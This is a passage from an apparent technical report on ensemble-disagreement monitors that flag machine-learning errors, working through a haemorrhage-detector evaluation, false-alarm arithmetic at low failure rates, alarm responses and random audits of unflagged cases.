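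The evaluation was retrospective and used 2,919 stored scans, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage. The results fill the four cells that any ensemble monitor can produce:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **All five networks agree with it** | 1,479 | 138 |
| **At least one disagrees** | 848 | 454 |

The detector made 592 errors, and at least one network disagreed with it on 77% of them. But an alarm that fired at any disagreement would also have flagged 36% of the detector's correct answers. All the networks agreed with the detector on the other 138 errors, which would have given the radiologist more confidence in a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues found that most of these scans showed either very subtle bleeding or features that strongly resemble it.

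The published counts also imply that 117 of these 138 shared errors were missed haemorrhages and 21 were false positives. The detector missed 532 haemorrhages in total, so all five networks agreed with it on 22% of its misses.

The stricter thresholds in the table reduce false alarms but catch far fewer errors. When the detector reports no haemorrhage, an alarm at any disagreement would catch 78% of the missed haemorrhages and flag 45% of the correctly cleared scans. Fang and colleagues set the alarm to fire only if all five networks disagree. Their reported gains in accuracy imply that this catches about 19% of the missed haemorrhages and flags about 1.5% of the correctly cleared scans.

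Haemorrhages are less common in hospital practice than in the test set, so Fang and colleagues recalculated the results for lower prevalences. If 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) have a haemorrhage, the detector misses about 20 of them. Based on these figures, the alarm would flag about four of those 20, along with about 14 scans that the detector had correctly cleared.

They judge that false alarms outweigh the benefit in this setting, because the 1.4% false alarm rate exceeds the 0.41% relative gain in accuracy. That comparison gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed haemorrhage. Fourteen extra reviews seem worthwhile to find four haemorrhages, and the 16 that remain undetected are the larger problem. The monitor was more useful when the detector reported a haemorrhage. At the same prevalence, reviewing the flagged scans raised the accuracy of those reports by a relative 38%, with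 false alarms on 0.14% of scans.

No radiologist responded to these alarms. The calculations assume that one would correct every flagged error, but a radiologist who is rushed, tired or facing a case that is hard for people too might not. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief based on the same evaluation, recommends making monitoring after deployment a core part of regulation. It also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data represented some groups poorly or differed from the test data.

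The study provides limited evidence about unforeseen shift. The test scans came from a different institution than the networks' training scans, but the task was familiar and nobody isolated a new kind of failure. The study mainly shows how a monitor handles difficult examples of a known problem. Fang and colleagues suggest training future monitors on artificial difficult cases, but somebody would again have to decide what difficult cases look like. The test of D3M on hospital records, like this study, used past data.

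### The alarm arithmetic

False alarms are a much heavier burden when failures are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are novel and mishandled. If the tripwire fires on 1% of the 999,000 ordinary inputs and 40% of the failures, it raises 9,990 false alarms and 400 true ones. Only about 4% of the alarms are real, and 600 failures go undetected.

If failures were ten times as common, the same tripwire would raise 4,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 29% of alarms would be true. Developers cannot know this percentage in advance for an unforeseen shift, because it depends on how often the new inputs appear.

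The next table shows what happens at other thresholds. It assumes that disagreement scores for ordinary inputs and for failures follow normal curves of the same width, spaced so that a 1% false alarm rate gives 40% detection.

| False alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarms | True alarms | Alarms that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 100 | 50 | 33% | 950 |
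| 0.1% | 15% | 999 | 150 | 13% | 850 |
| 1% | 40% | 9,990 | 400 | 3.8% | 600 |
| 5% | 67% | 49,950 | 670 | 1.3% | 330 |
| 10% | 79% | 99,900 | 790 | 0.8% | 210 |

These curves correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, close to the deep ensemble's score for distinguishing house numbers from familiar photographs. So a detector with a high benchmark score can still produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

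Each additional failure takes more reviews to find. At the 1% threshold, people review about 26 alarms for each failure they find. Moving from 1% to 5% finds another 270 failures but adds 39,960 false alarms, or about 149 reviews for each additional failure. The change to 5% is worthwhile only if preventing one failure is worth at least that many reviews.

Shared errors would also make the results worse than the table shows. Suppose the members agree on the wrong answer for 500 of the 1,000 failures, so that these inputs have the same scores as ordinary ones. At a 10% false alarm rate, the tripwire would catch about 390 of the other 500 failures but only 50 of these, by chance.

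A better signal can reduce both the number of extra calculations and the number of failures. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test by Podryabinkin and Shapeev, the latter also an author of the review, that used an extrapolation grade instead of an ensemble. The grade measures how far an arrangement of atoms lies outside the range covered by the training set. Raising its threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error barely changed, but the largest error rose. In a simulation of lithium, labelling by this grade prevented every failure with about 50 extra calculations, whereas labelling at fixed intervals used 1,500 and still allowed failures.

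### Choosing what an alarm does

The right threshold depends on what the system does when an alarm fires. The four main responses differ in speed, in cost and in what happens while nobody acts:

| Response | Delay | Main cost | Harm of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | None before the system stops, but the task remains undone | Lost work | High if nobody else takes over |
| Fall back on a cautious action | Very short | Slower or poorer performance | Low only if the fallback is safe in the new situation |
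| Escalate to a person | Seconds to hours | The person's time and attention | Grows while the case waits |
| Request a label | Minutes to weeks | A calculation, a test or an expert's judgement | Low if the system can pause |

Abstaining works well for a brain-scan detector if a radiologist will read the scan anyway. It works less well if the hospital uses the detector to decide which scans to read first, because a patient with a haemorrhage might wait longer. A moving car, as in the driving experiments, needs a fallback that works immediately, such as slowing down. Requesting a label suits neural potentials because the simulation can wait and the label improves the next version of the model.

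A system can also combine responses, depending on how high the score is. *Systematic Atomic Structure Datasets for Machine Learning Potentials* (2022) describes simulations with two thresholds on the extrapolation grade. The software saves arrangements above the first threshold for later labelling and continues, but it aborts the run if the grade passes the second, which DP-GEN's upper threshold does not do. Researchers then label the saved arrangements, retrain the potential and restart the simulation, repeating this until it finishes without crossing the second threshold. A hospital could similarly send cases with moderate disagreement to an overnight queue and those with strong disagreement to the doctor on duty.

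Escalation works only if the person is likely to notice what the models missed. There is good evidence that radiologists do this for brain haemorrhages. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several hospitals, radiologists diagnosed all 45 haemorrhages that the AI missed, and the AI detected all 12 that radiologists missed. Their errors therefore overlapped far less than those of the commercial detector and the five networks in the EMM, which unanimously supported 138 of the detector's mistakes.

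False alarms take up reviewers' time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes a study in which radiologists' median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when an AI product wrongly flagged a haemorrhage. The study concluded that the delays might outweigh the benefits where there are many scans and few haemorrhages. If each of the 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example caused the same delay, reviewers would spend about 205 extra hours, or 31 minutes for each failure found.

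For comparison, *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* reports results for a single model's confidence score. Sending scans with confidence below 60% to a radiologist added 73 reviews and reduced missed haemorrhages from 19 to 16. That is about 24 reviews for each additional haemorrhage found, close to the 26 in the example. Most of the missed haemorrhages had high confidence scores.

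Reading time does not measure how false alarms affect reviewers' attention. Fang and colleagues warn that false alarms may reduce trust in a monitor, but they did not observe people using one over several weeks. If reviewers became used to false alarms and dismissed a quarter of the real ones, the 400 detections in the example would fall to 300. A threshold that looks best on stored data may therefore be too sensitive in practice, and only a live trial can measure how reviewers respond.

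### Auditing the cases without alarms

The routine records of a deployed monitor contain its alarms and what reviewers found when they checked them. They seldom contain errors on which the ensemble members agreed, because nobody had a reason to check those cases. In the example, the record would show 400 failures caught and might show none missed, just as it would if the monitor were perfect and only 400 failures had occurred.

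DP-GEN has this gap by design. In the copper run, it accepted every prediction with a score below 0.05 eV/Å without calculating the true forces. Kahle and Zipoli could find confident errors because they had correct forces for all their test arrangements, regardless of how much the models disagreed. Fang and colleagues could likewise count 138 shared errors only because every scan in their test set already had a reliable diagnosis.

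Operators of a deployed system can obtain similar evidence by labeling a random sample of the cases on which the members agreed. The sample often has to be large. In the example, 600 of the 989,610 inputs that raise no alarm are failures, or about 0.06%. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 45% chance of containing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 4,900 reviews, roughly half as many as the alarms already require.

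A small audit that finds no failures provides little reassurance. If 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged inputs are all handled correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 989,610 unflagged inputs, that would mean nearly 3,000 failures that raised no alarm.

Audits are more practical when shared errors are common. In the EMM's test set, the detector was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it, so checking 34 such scans would give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At a prevalence of 5%, the published counts imply that about 0.9% of the scans unanimously judged clear would contain a haemorrhage, so an audit would need to check about 340 of them for the same chance of finding an error.

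Operators can also use an audit to estimate the detection rate, which they can't calculate from the alarm record alone. Suppose they check 10,000 unflagged inputs and find six failures. That suggests about 594 failures among all the unflagged inputs. With 400 failures caught, the estimated detection rate is 400 out of 994, or 40%. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six failures, but it does show that the monitor misses many.

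The people who label the sample should not see the agreement level. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence, and it could influence an auditor in the same way. The sample should also be random. Chepkasov and colleagues point out that data chosen for high uncertainty do not represent the inputs a model will meet, so an error rate measured on such data can be misleading.

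Labelling randomly chosen inputs also helps with training. Marcolongo and colleagues, whose work Kahle and Zipoli discuss, improved a neural potential by labelling randomly chosen arrangements from its simulations, and the resulting model was accurate. Operators can therefore label both the inputs on which the ensemble disagrees and a random sample, and add both to the next training set. The random sample can reveal errors that every member shares, but it is unlikely to include a very rare failure before it does harm.
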